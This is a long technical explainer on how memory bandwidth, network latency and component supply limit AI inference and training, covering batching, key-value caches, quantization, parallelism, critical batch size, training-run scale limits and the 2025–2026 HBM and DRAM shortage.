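An operator can use each fetched parameter more than once by writing the answers to several requests at the same time. The number of requests is the batch size, *b*. JAX's *All About Transformer Inference* derives the effect for one matrix multiplication, in which *b* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, meet a parameter matrix with *d* rows and *f* columns. The multiplication takes 2·b·d·f FLOP. With 16-bit numbers, the chip moves 2(bd + df + bf) bytes, counting the inputs, the parameters and the results. The intensity is therefore

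I = 1 / (1/b + 1/d + 1/f)

Since *d* and *f* are in the thousands, *I* roughly equals *b* for ordinary batches. An H100 therefore needs a batch of about 295 requests to reach the crossover. The exact formula gives about 325 for a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384.

Lower precision doesn't reduce the number of requests needed if the arithmetic also speeds up. An 8-bit parameter takes half as many bytes, so the intensity is about 2*b*. But the H100's crossover also doubles, so the chip still needs 295 requests. Rubin needs about 208 with 16-bit numbers and 456 with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

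Up to the crossover, additional requests add almost no delay, as long as the chip spends most of its time reading the parameters. In the Llama 3 8B example, a chip could serve 295 users at 209 tokens a second each, the same speed it would give a single user. Beyond the crossover, each extra request slows down all the others.

A mixture-of-experts model needs a much larger batch to reach the crossover. The chips have to fetch every expert that any request in the batch uses, but each token passes through only a few of them. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of technical notes, therefore counts the total parameters for memory and only the active ones for arithmetic. The DeepSeek-V3 model has about 37 billion active parameters out of roughly 700 billion, so its batch has to be about 19 times as large as a dense model's, or some 5,600 requests on H100s. This applies when the batch uses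 nearly all the experts, which much smaller batches already do. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts at random, 32 requests use about 64% of them and 100 requests use 96%.

### The key-value cache

Batching helps with the parameters because all requests share them. It does not help with the data that the model stores separately for each request. In every layer, the attention mechanism calculates a key and a value for each token. Later tokens are compared with the key to see how relevant the earlier token is, and the value is the information they take from it. To avoid calculating these numbers again at every step, the system keeps them in a key-value cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes for 16-bit numbers:

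2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that work side by side. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, so a token takes 328 kilobytes (KB) across all layers. A text of 131,072 tokens, which the later version 3.1 can read, fills 42.9 GB. The model's parameters fill 140 GB, so four such texts take more memory than the whole model.

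Suppose eight H100s, with 640 GB of memory and a combined bandwidth of 26.8 TB/s, run this model. After the parameters, 500 GB remain for caches, if we ignore other working data:

| Load | Data read per step | Time to read it | Time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request of 4,096 tokens | 141 GB | 5.3 ms | 0.02 ms |
| 372 requests of 4,096 tokens | 639 GB | 24 ms | 7.1 ms |
| 11 requests of 131,072 tokens | 612 GB | 23 ms | 0.7 ms |

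With short texts, the system can serve more than 295 requests at once, but reading data from memory takes over three times as long as the arithmetic because most of the data comes from the caches. With long texts, 11 requests fill the memory, and the arithmetic units are busy about 3% of the time.

The intensity of attention doesn't depend on batch size, since each request uses only its own cache. The formula in *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 FLOP per byte for Llama 3 70B, below the crossover of 295. Older models, in which every head has its own keys and values, reach only about 1. Consistent with this, *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) measured between 0.5 and 1 operation per byte at both small and large batch sizes. At the largest batches, attention used all the available memory bandwidth in every model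 tested.

### Why memory has fallen behind

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue that chip designers have emphasized arithmetic too much for language model inference. Between 2012 and 2022, the peak arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. By 2022, a program therefore had to do almost five times as many operations per byte fetched from memory before arithmetic became the limit. They expect the gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth to keep growing.

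The 80-fold figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use but AI rarely does. From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 5.7-fold, 16-bit speed fourfold and 8-bit speed 8.8-fold. So arithmetic has kept outpacing bandwidth only in the low-precision formats that developers are moving to. Memory capacity grew just 3.6-fold.

The price of HBM also rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, according to Ma and Patterson, because taller stacks of memory chips are harder to make. Their source is a bank's report from 2024, so the last part of that rise is presumably a forecast. From 2022 to 2025, the price of DDR4, the ordinary memory in servers and desktop computers, fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. All memory prices jumped in 2026 amid a shortage, but Ma and Patterson expect the long-term trends to continue. Memory chips are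 also getting denser more slowly. A fourfold increase in capacity used to take three to six years, but the current one will take more than ten.

Models' memory needs are growing. Mixture-of-experts models have to store their inactive parameters as well as their active ones. Long documents take up space in the key-value cache before the model generates anything, and reasoning models add to the cache as they generate their chains of thought. In Llama 3 70B, a chain of 32,000 tokens adds 10.5 GB to the cache. Doubling the chain's length doubles both the number of tokens generated and the average amount of the chain's cache read for each one, so total traffic from that cache rises fourfold. In Ma and Patterson's list of trends, only diffusion, which generates a whole output at once and then refines it, mainly requires more arithmetic.

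### Storing fewer bytes

Lower precision reduces the size of every transfer from memory. According to NVIDIA (2022), 8-bit numbers on the H100 need half the storage of 16-bit ones and double the arithmetic speed. Developers can also compress only the parameters and leave the arithmetic at 16 bits. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, a method that compresses parameters to three or four bits with very little loss of accuracy. It can compress a model with 175 billion parameters in a few chip-hours. At four bits, Llama 3 70B takes 35 GB instead of 140 GB, so a single H100 can hold the model and one text of 131,072 tokens. The batch needed to reach the crossover falls to about 74, because each byte holds two parameters.

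The numbers a model calculates as it runs are harder to compress than its parameters. In models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, a few of these numbers are around a hundred times larger than the rest, so simple 8-bit rounding makes the model much worse. Some methods keep the outliers at higher precision, while others rescale the model to shift part of the difference in size into the parameters.

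Model designers can also shrink the key-value cache directly. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads in groups of eight, which cuts its cache to an eighth. Multi-query attention goes further, with one set for all heads. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers and stores only that. The table combines figures from Patel and Singh with those from DeepSeek's own *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025):

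| Model | Attention | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Full | 4,700 KB | 618 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | Full | 524 KB | 68.7 GB |
| Llama 3 8B | Grouped | 131 KB | 17.2 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped | 516 KB | 67.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |

Some of these models can't read texts this long, so their last column only illustrates how the cache grows.

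Sharing keys and values lowers quality somewhat. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that grouped and multi-query attention, which share them, perform worse than full attention, while latent attention performs better with a much smaller cache. That comparison comes from DeepSeek's own work on its V2 model. Latent attention needs extra matrix multiplications to compress and expand the data, though *LIMINAL* notes that the system can merge the expansion with calculations it already does.

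In several recent models, most layers attend to only part of the text. According to Tschand and colleagues, only 10 of the 60 layers in Google's Gemma 4 31B attend to the whole text, and the other 50 attend to the last 1,024 tokens. If the layers are otherwise alike, this reduces the cache for 131,072 tokens by a factor of nearly six. GLM-5.2, another open model, selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens at each step. It therefore reads far less data, but it must still store the cache for the whole text and search an index of it.

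### Getting more from each fetch

Speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic capacity to reduce memory traffic. A small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, much as it processes a prompt. It keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. If it accepts each proposal with 80% probability, four proposals yield an average of 3.4 tokens per step instead of one. The large model processes five positions in each step, so it does about 50% more arithmetic per token.

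This extra arithmetic adds almost no time for a single user, but it does slow a large batch, because checking several tokens per request raises intensity just as adding requests does. *PAPI* (2025) illustrates this with Meta's OPT-30B on an A100, the H100's predecessor. The A100's crossover is about 161 FLOP per byte. With 32 requests, arithmetic became the limit for the parameter layers once the system checked more than six tokens per request, or about 200 across the batch. Memory still limited attention throughout.

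Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. This keeps long prompts from interrupting other users' answers and lets operators choose hardware and batch sizes for each phase. However, the system then has to copy each request's cache from one group to the other. Copying the 42.9 GB cache in the Llama example over a 100 GB per second link takes 0.43 seconds.

Tschand and colleagues split decode itself, keeping attention over the whole text on the chips that do prefill and moving the parts that use a fixed amount of memory to chips with faster memory. In tests on eight B200s, NVIDIA's generation before Rubin, this produced 31% to 56% more tokens per joule than the best arrangement of ordinary chips, depending on the model. The advantage grew as the text got longer. But the chips with faster memory were B200s adjusted to imitate a different design, and their power use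 was estimated. Most of the group also works for NVIDIA, which sells the combination they recommend.

### Faster and larger memories

The fastest memory is static random-access memory (SRAM) on the processor itself, but it takes up a lot of chip area. Groq 3, an inference chip that NVIDIA sells alongside Rubin, has about 500 megabytes of SRAM that it reads at around 80 TB/s, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*. It can read its entire memory in about 6 microseconds, while an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its own. Tschand and colleagues put the crossover of such a chip at 8.2 FLOP per byte, so decode attention can keep most of its arithmetic units busy.

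SRAM chips hold too little data for large models. A model with a trillion 4-bit parameters would need over a thousand Groq chips, before counting any cache. Ma and Patterson point out that Cerebras and Groq both designed chips that relied on SRAM alone and later had to add external memory as models outgrew them. NVIDIA addresses the limit by pairing Groq chips with its Rubin GPUs, and projects up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models.

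High-bandwidth flash would provide much more capacity than HBM. It stacks flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks ordinary memory chips. Ma and Patterson compare a planned 512 GB flash stack with a 48 GB HBM4 stack that has the same read bandwidth, about 1.6 TB/s. But the flash stack could draw up to twice the power, takes microseconds to begin a read, and wears out after a limited number of writes. They therefore recommend flash for parameters and slowly changing reference material, and HBM for the key-value cache.

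Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, simulated putting the cache in flash too. With eight accelerators, batches could be 1.3 to 5.3 times larger than with HBM, and one accelerator could run models that otherwise needed at least four. But these gains depend on a read speed that no product has reached. When they assumed the speed of existing low-latency flash, batches were often smaller than with HBM, because the system could not read its larger memory quickly enough. In most cases, three years of use also required far more than the 100,000 write cycles that the best current flash survives. In large systems, throughput rose less than batch size. With 16 accelerators and long texts, throughput for Llama 4 Maverick rose 4% when users were waiting for answers and 15% for work that could run overnight.

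### The energy cost of moving data

Patel and Singh quote 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) as the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from external memory, compared with a few picojoules for one arithmetic operation. The memory figure is equivalent to about 160 to 325 picojoules per byte. These figures are for chips made with a 45-nanometre process, which is many generations old, and current high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses much less energy. Dividing power by bandwidth in Ma and Patterson's comparison gives about 24 picojoules per byte for HBM4, 59 for the LPDDR5 memory used in phones and laptops, and 235 for DDR5 server memory.

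An H100 that reached its peak 16-bit speed at its maximum power of 700 watts would use 0.7 picojoules per FLOP, including overheads. At that rate, fetching a byte from HBM4 takes about as much energy as 35 FLOP. For a single user of Llama 3 70B, fetching the parameters uses 3.4 joules per token, while the arithmetic uses only 0.1. With 100 requests in the batch, the fetching energy per token falls to 0.03 joules, less than the arithmetic uses. Patel and Singh conclude that moving data dominates the energy use of AI chips. By these numbers, that is true for small batches and long texts, but not for prefill or training.

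Idle hardware also wastes energy, since arithmetic units draw some power while they wait for data. Moving the processor closer to the memory can save energy. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting arithmetic units in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would cut the power two- to threefold at the same bandwidth. Such stacks are hard to cool, but decode needs so little arithmetic that the units could run slowly.

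### Phones and personal computers

A data centre can share each fetch of a model's parameters across a batch of hundreds of users, but a phone usually serves one user and has to fetch all the active parameters for every token. Its memory is also slower. HBM isn't feasible in a phone, as Ma and Patterson note, and a typical LPDDR5 module holds 16 GB and delivers 51 GB per second. A model with 8 billion 4-bit parameters takes up only 4 GB of the module, but reading it for every token limits the phone to about 13 tokens per second. At that speed, the memory alone draws about 3 watts, which is a lot for a phone battery. Adding arithmetic units to the phone would not make it generate tokens any faster.

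Personal computers built for AI have more memory but the same imbalance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. *HyPAIC* (Ha, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) examines NVIDIA's DGX Spark, which has 128 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 273 GB per second and a peak of 500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Its crossover, about 1,830 operations per byte, is almost the same as Rubin's. Using all of its arithmetic capacity would take over 450 simultaneous requests, and its owner may have only a few. The largest model that fits has 227 billion 4-bit parameters and leaves no room for a cache. A dense model of that size would generate about two tokens per second.

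Mixtures of experts save more memory bandwidth on personal computers than in data centres. A machine with a single user fetches only the experts that the current token needs, while a large batch in a data centre needs many more. Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, activates 32 billion of them per token, or about 18 GB at four bits. A DGX Spark could fetch that much 15 times a second, but the whole model takes 562 GB, which is too much for its memory. In Ha and colleagues' simulations, reading the missing experts from a solid-state drive cut the speed to fewer than ten tokens per second, and acceptable performance required eight linked machines.

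With high-bandwidth flash for the parameters, one simulated machine matched the throughput of those eight. Storing the parameters would not wear out the flash the way storing the cache does, because the parameters never change during inference. Ha and colleagues work for SK hynix, which is helping to develop this memory. They acknowledge that its power and cooling needs are still a serious obstacle in a desktop computer.

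## What limits the size of a single training run?

A developer can make a training run larger by running it longer, using faster chips or using more chips. Runs rarely last more than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because the hardware and methods would be out of date before the model came out. Most of the growth in training runs has therefore come from adding chips. The first transformer trained on 8 chips for 12 hours in 2017, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s for 72 days.

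All the chips in a run work on one set of parameters, so they have to keep exchanging results. Engineers measure the effect of these exchanges and other delays with model FLOP utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the arithmetic of training. Meta's chips could have done about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 72 days at peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so utilisation was around 40%.

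### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, calculate the gradient (how the loss would change with each parameter) and update the parameters. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for how much data each way of dividing this work sends over the network. The last column of the table applies them to a 100-layer model with 121 billion parameters, trained on 4,096 chips with 4 million tokens per batch. The chips hold 64 copies of the model. Each copy consists of 8 groups of layers, with 8 chips per group, the same arrangement that the developers of the open model Falcon-180B used.

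| Method | How it divides the work | What the chips exchange | Numbers sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each copy of the model processes part of the batch | Gradients, once per step | 15 trillion |
| Tensor parallelism | Each chip holds part of every matrix | Partial results, after every one or two matrix multiplications | 138 trillion |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each chip holds some of the layers | Results for each token, between groups of layers | 0.7 trillion |
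| Expert parallelism | Each chip holds some of the experts in a mixture of experts | Results for each token, on the way to its next expert | None in a dense model |

Tensor parallelism sends the most data, most often. Developers therefore usually keep it inside a server, where NVIDIA's NVLink joins eight H100s at high speed, and use the slower network between servers for the other exchanges.

Pipeline parallelism sends little data between chips but can leave some of them idle, because the chips holding the last group of layers must wait for the first tokens to pass through all the others. To reduce the wait, developers split the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the layers. With P groups of layers and m microbatches, chips are idle for (P−1)/(P−1+m) of the time. For 8 groups, that is 88% if the batch stays whole and 18% with 32 microbatches. A newer schedule fills the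 gaps with calculations that can wait, and removes the idle time if there are at least 2P−1 microbatches. But when microbatches are small, a chip processes fewer tokens each time it fetches a parameter from memory, so its memory bandwidth can become the limit.

Combining the methods keeps traffic down because each method's traffic grows with the number of parts it creates, while the number of chips is the product of all these numbers. If the model fitted on one chip and each of the 4,096 chips in the example held a full copy, gradient traffic would be 65 times as high.

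### The critical batch size

Data and pipeline parallelism both divide the batch, so a larger batch can occupy more chips. It also gives a more accurate gradient, since it averages over more text. Once the gradient is accurate enough, though, further averaging hardly reduces the number of steps. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe this with a formula from McCandlish and colleagues (2018). To reach a given loss with batch size B, a run needs

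tokens = D_min · (1 + B/B_crit) and steps = S_min · (1 + B_crit/B)

D_min and S_min are the fewest tokens and the fewest steps that could reach that loss. At the critical batch size, B_crit, the run needs twice the minimum of each. Raising the batch size to five times B_crit cuts the steps by 40% but triples the tokens and the compute. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out that the largest batch a cluster can handle may therefore be a poor choice.

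Bergsma's group trained hundreds of models on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. The critical batch size grew as a power of the number of training tokens, D, and didn't depend on model size. They quote a similar law by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who measured a critical batch size of 22.9 × D^0.47 tokens on a model with 302 million parameters. For 15 trillion training tokens, this gives a batch of about 36 million tokens. Zhang's definition is stricter because it allows only 20% more training tokens than the minimum. By the formula above, a batch reaches that limit at a fifth of B_crit.

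In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a run. They took saved versions of OLMo, a family of open models, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for models with both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. A new 1-billion-parameter run that started with small batches and doubled their size twice needed 43% fewer steps than the original run and ended with a slightly lower loss.

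The critical batch size probably depends on the training method too. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), raising the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the loss by less than 0.004 in a run of only 10.4 billion tokens. Under Zhang's law, the critical size for a run of that length would be 1.2 million tokens.

### Where efficiency starts to fall

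Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run can be if it has to finish in three months. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a model ten times as large needs a hundred times as many chips. The work in a single step grows more slowly, in proportion to model size times batch size. If batch size grows as the cube root of model size, as they assume, each step involves only about 22 times as much work. Each chip then does less than a quarter as much work per step and has to exchange results 4.6 times as often.

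Smaller pieces of work also need more communication per operation. Suppose a server multiplies a piece of a matrix, d numbers wide and d high, by the data for n tokens. The arithmetic grows as d²n, but the results it must exchange grow as dn, so halving d cuts the arithmetic to a quarter and the communication to a half. For a server with eight H100s, the network is fast enough if d is at least about 26,400, and the memory is fast enough if n is at least about 590.

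These minimum sizes determine how many servers a run can use efficiently. Suppose a model has 12.7 trillion parameters in 100 layers, each layer has its own servers, and the batch is 4 million tokens. Keeping the pipeline full takes about 200 microbatches. At 590 tokens per microbatch, the batch is large enough for 34 copies of the model. Each layer's matrices are large enough to split into 91 pieces. With one server per piece, 34 copies of 100 layers use about 308,000 servers, or 2.5 million H100s. At full speed, these do 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, which matches what a compute-optimal model of this size needs. For larger models, the number of servers needed to finish in three months grows with the square of model size, but the number that can be kept busy grows only in proportion to it.

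A fuller simulation, which includes several levels of memory and network, gave the same limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, defined as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what one chip can sustain alone. The limit for the older A100 was higher, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its links and memory. A developer can exceed the limit by buying more chips and accepting lower utilisation. If utilisation is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider typical, ten times as many chips still give 4.6 times the speed.

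### The latency wall

Adding chips can't shorten operations that have to happen one after another. In a 100-layer model, a training step takes two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, forward and backward, or 400 sequential operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each. About half of that is the shortest time an A100 took to complete any matrix multiplication in their tests, and the rest is for network communication.

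A step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens per step, the run can process 8,600 trillion tokens, enough for a compute-optimal model with 430 trillion parameters. Training that model takes 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP, and a larger compute-optimal run could not finish in three months however many chips it used. Current runs are far from this limit, since one multiplication in Falcon-180B's training took about a millisecond.

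### How firm the limits are

*Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (Jha, 2026) still repeats both limits without revision. But each limit depends on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say they have only weak evidence for how that ratio grows. They inferred the number of layers from the models that Hoffmann's group had trained, which were not designed to find the best depth. Their model also leaves out the attention mechanism and assumes that the work divides evenly between experts.

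The next table shows how the efficiency limit for H100s moves when one assumption changes:

| Change | Efficiency limit, FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 |
| Batch size grows by Zhang's law | 3 × 10^30 |
| Batch size grows by a law from DeepSeek | 3 × 10^33 |

Faster links help much more if latency also falls. Epoch AI doubts that it will fall soon, because latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware property. Larger batches also raise the limit that latency sets on the size of a training run, and they require no new hardware.

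The 2025 measurements suggest a limit above 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The original assumption about batch size comes from a theory that ties the critical batch size to the model's loss, but Bergsma's group found that it depends on the amount of data, in line with Zhang's law. Merrill's group found that gradient noise, the theory's usual indicator of the critical size, underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Reaching 3 × 10^30 FLOP would still require batches of over 300 million tokens, about 20 times the level at which the critical size plateaued in Merrill's measurements. DeepSeek's law is weaker evidence for a higher limit because it describes the batch size with the lowest loss, and many of the models used to derive it were trained on more text than the compute-optimal amount.

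Both limits rise with the square of the run's length, so training for six months instead of three would raise them fourfold. According to Epoch AI, run lengths have grown by about 20% a year since 2010 but are unlikely to exceed a year. A developer who commits to one method for that long misses the improvements that others make in the meantime.

### Failing chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips never fail. While training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. When one chip stops, the others soon have to wait for it, and the developer usually restarts the run from the last saved copy of the parameters. At the same rate per chip, a run on 2.5 million H100s would stop every 73 seconds.

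If saving takes s seconds and a failure comes every F seconds, a run loses at least about √(2s/F) of its time to saving and repeating work. If each save takes ten seconds, the loss is 4% at Meta's rate of failure and roughly half at one failure every 73 seconds. Very large runs would therefore have to continue without the failed part, for instance by leaving out one of the 34 copies of the model until a spare server is ready. If the replacement took a minute, about one copy would be missing at any time, reducing the speed by 3%. Epoch AI regards failures as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, which seems right if replacement is that quick.

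### Training across several sites

Developers may want to spread a run over several sites because no single site has enough power. Data parallelism suits this best, since the copies of the model exchange gradients only once per step. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way across several data centres.

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 how distance would limit a training run spread across the United States. One exchange of gradients around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre takes at least 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for 240 million steps. That is enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens, but only 2.7 × 10^29 with batches of 4 million.

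Bandwidth is the tighter limit. Exchanging the gradients of a model with 16 trillion parameters takes about 5 seconds through a single 51-terabit-per-second switch, which limits the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But operators can install many switches and fibres in parallel, and Epoch AI expected links that could support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP by 2030.

Sites can also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site takes many training steps alone before the sites combine their changes to the model. Google researchers reported in 2025 that, with good settings, DiLoCo nearly matched or slightly beat ordinary training for models with up to 10 billion parameters. The company Prime Intellect had already used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with machines on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well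 under a hundredth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so it is only weak evidence about the largest runs.

### Waiting for long tasks

In reinforcement learning, a step can't finish until the model has completed its attempts at the tasks. At 100 tokens a second, a 32,000-token answer takes over five minutes. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 steps, which would take 27 days if each step took that long. If each step involves a software task that takes an agent eight hours, only 270 sequential steps fit in three months, compared with the two billion that the latency wall allows in pretraining.

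More chips let the model attempt more tasks at once, but beyond some number of attempts, the gradient hardly improves. Generating answers up to eight updates ahead, as Khatri's group did, would raise the 270 steps to about 2,200, but the model would then learn from answers written by an outdated version of itself. Prime Intellect accepted this in 2025, when it used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on machines around the world. Long tasks could therefore limit the length of useful RL training well before the network does.

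### How close current runs are

In 2024, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to reach the efficiency limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in around three years, but at its own growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, that 400-fold increase would take about four. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a fortieth of the limit. At the same growth rate, training runs would reach the limit around the end of 2027. *Slowdown After 2028* considers a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, a fifth of the limit, possible on a 2026 cluster.

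Public text runs out at about the same scale, since a compute-optimal run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP would use the whole effective stock that Epoch AI estimates. Money becomes a problem at a somewhat larger scale. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over $1 trillion, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, and one at the latency wall more than $20 trillion.

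## Which component limits the supply of AI chips?

A training run on 2.5 million accelerators, as in the previous section's example, is possible only if manufacturers can make that many. Each accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging to join the two, and a handful of companies supply all three. Packaging was the scarcest in late 2024, and memory became the scarcest during 2025. By the end of 2026, buyers were short of all three.

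### What goes into an accelerator

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Manufacturers use light to print its circuits, layer by layer, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, which they cut into dies. Names such as "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre" refer to successive generations of this process. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Samsung and Intel make the rest.

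SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the HBM stacks, which are layers of DRAM, the type of memory that computers and phones use. TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging process places the logic die and the stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon. The wires in this layer are short and dense enough to carry the data traffic between the die and the stacks, which ordinary packaging can't do.

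A new factory takes three to five years to reach mass production, according to HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年*. The owner has to put up the building, install the equipment and raise the yield, the share of chips that work. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a data vendor's digest of company statements, reports that equipment now takes 12 to 24 months to arrive, up from about six before the boom. Memory makers also have reason to be cautious, because they have to guess demand several years ahead when they start a factory. When prices collapsed in 2023, SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won, according to TechRadar's opinion article *The AI infrastructure paradox*.

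### How much of each component AI uses

The best public figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which covers NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimated how many chips each company had produced, multiplied this by the components in each type of chip, allowed for faulty parts, and compared the result with total supply. It measured logic and packaging in wafers and HBM in dollars.

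The last column of the table shows how much more of each component the four companies could have obtained, without any new capacity, by outbidding every other buyer:

| Component | Share used by the four companies | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers, 2024–2025 | about 11% | ninefold |
| CoWoS packaging, after the 2025 expansion | 80–85% | 18–25% |
| HBM, second half of 2025 | nearly all | almost none |

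The four companies could have increased their supply of logic wafers more easily than their supply of HBM, because they bought a small share of the wafers but nearly all of the HBM. To double their supply of wafers, they would have needed about an eighth of what all other buyers used, and makers of phones and computers will give up wafers if the price is high enough. The AI companies could easily have afforded this, because logic makes up only about 13% of the component cost of their chips. Paying 50% more for it would have raised that cost by 6.5%. They could not have doubled their supply of HBM at once at any price, because there were almost no other buyers to outbid.

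Packaging reached a similar limit first. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, but the shortage eased as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM jumped in early 2025 and kept rising, because they were making chips with more memory and because new US export controls had shut out Chinese customers, who had bought about 7 million stacks from Samsung in December 2024 alone. The export controls make the jump weaker evidence of a shortage, since excluding Chinese customers raised the four companies' share but also left more HBM for them to buy. Better evidence is that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines.

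The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI also estimated how the cost divides between components. The ranges in brackets assume that one component's cost is at one extreme of its uncertainty and all the others are at the opposite extreme:

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
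|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (42–62%) | 63% (54–73%) |
| Packaging | 19% (12–27%) | 15% (9–22%) |
| Logic | 14% (10–20%) | 13% (9–19%) |
| Other parts | 15% (11–21%) | 10% (7–12%) |

The two ranges for memory overlap, but an error in the assumed price of HBM would probably affect the estimates for both dates in the same way, so the rise is more certain than the ranges suggest. Part of the rise comes from chip design rather than scarcity. Designers have been adding more memory because memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text. NVIDIA's B300, for example, has 288 GB of HBM, about twice as much as the H200.

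### How the HBM shortage spread to ordinary memory

HBM makers can produce more by using wafers that would otherwise become ordinary DRAM, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte. If a company moves a tenth of its DRAM wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary memory falls by 10%, and it gains only a third as many gigabytes of HBM as it loses. HBM supply can therefore grow more than its small market suggests, but only by leaving much less memory for buyers outside AI.

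The shortage has spread beyond AI chips. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a standard part in computers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369%*. Global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%. Phone and computer shipments fell by about 20%.

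Ordinary memory may now be more profitable than HBM. At $48, a DDR5 chip costs $3 per gigabit. The research firm TrendForce expects HBM4, the latest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). But a gigabit of HBM takes up as much wafer capacity as three gigabits of ordinary memory, so HBM would bring in only $1 to $1.83 from the capacity needed to make one gigabit of DDR5, compared with $3 for the DDR5 itself. HK01 attributes the move to HBM to its much higher profits, and HBM may have been more profitable when ordinary memory was cheap. At current prices, a memory maker without long-term HBM contracts would have good reason to move wafers back to ordinary memory.

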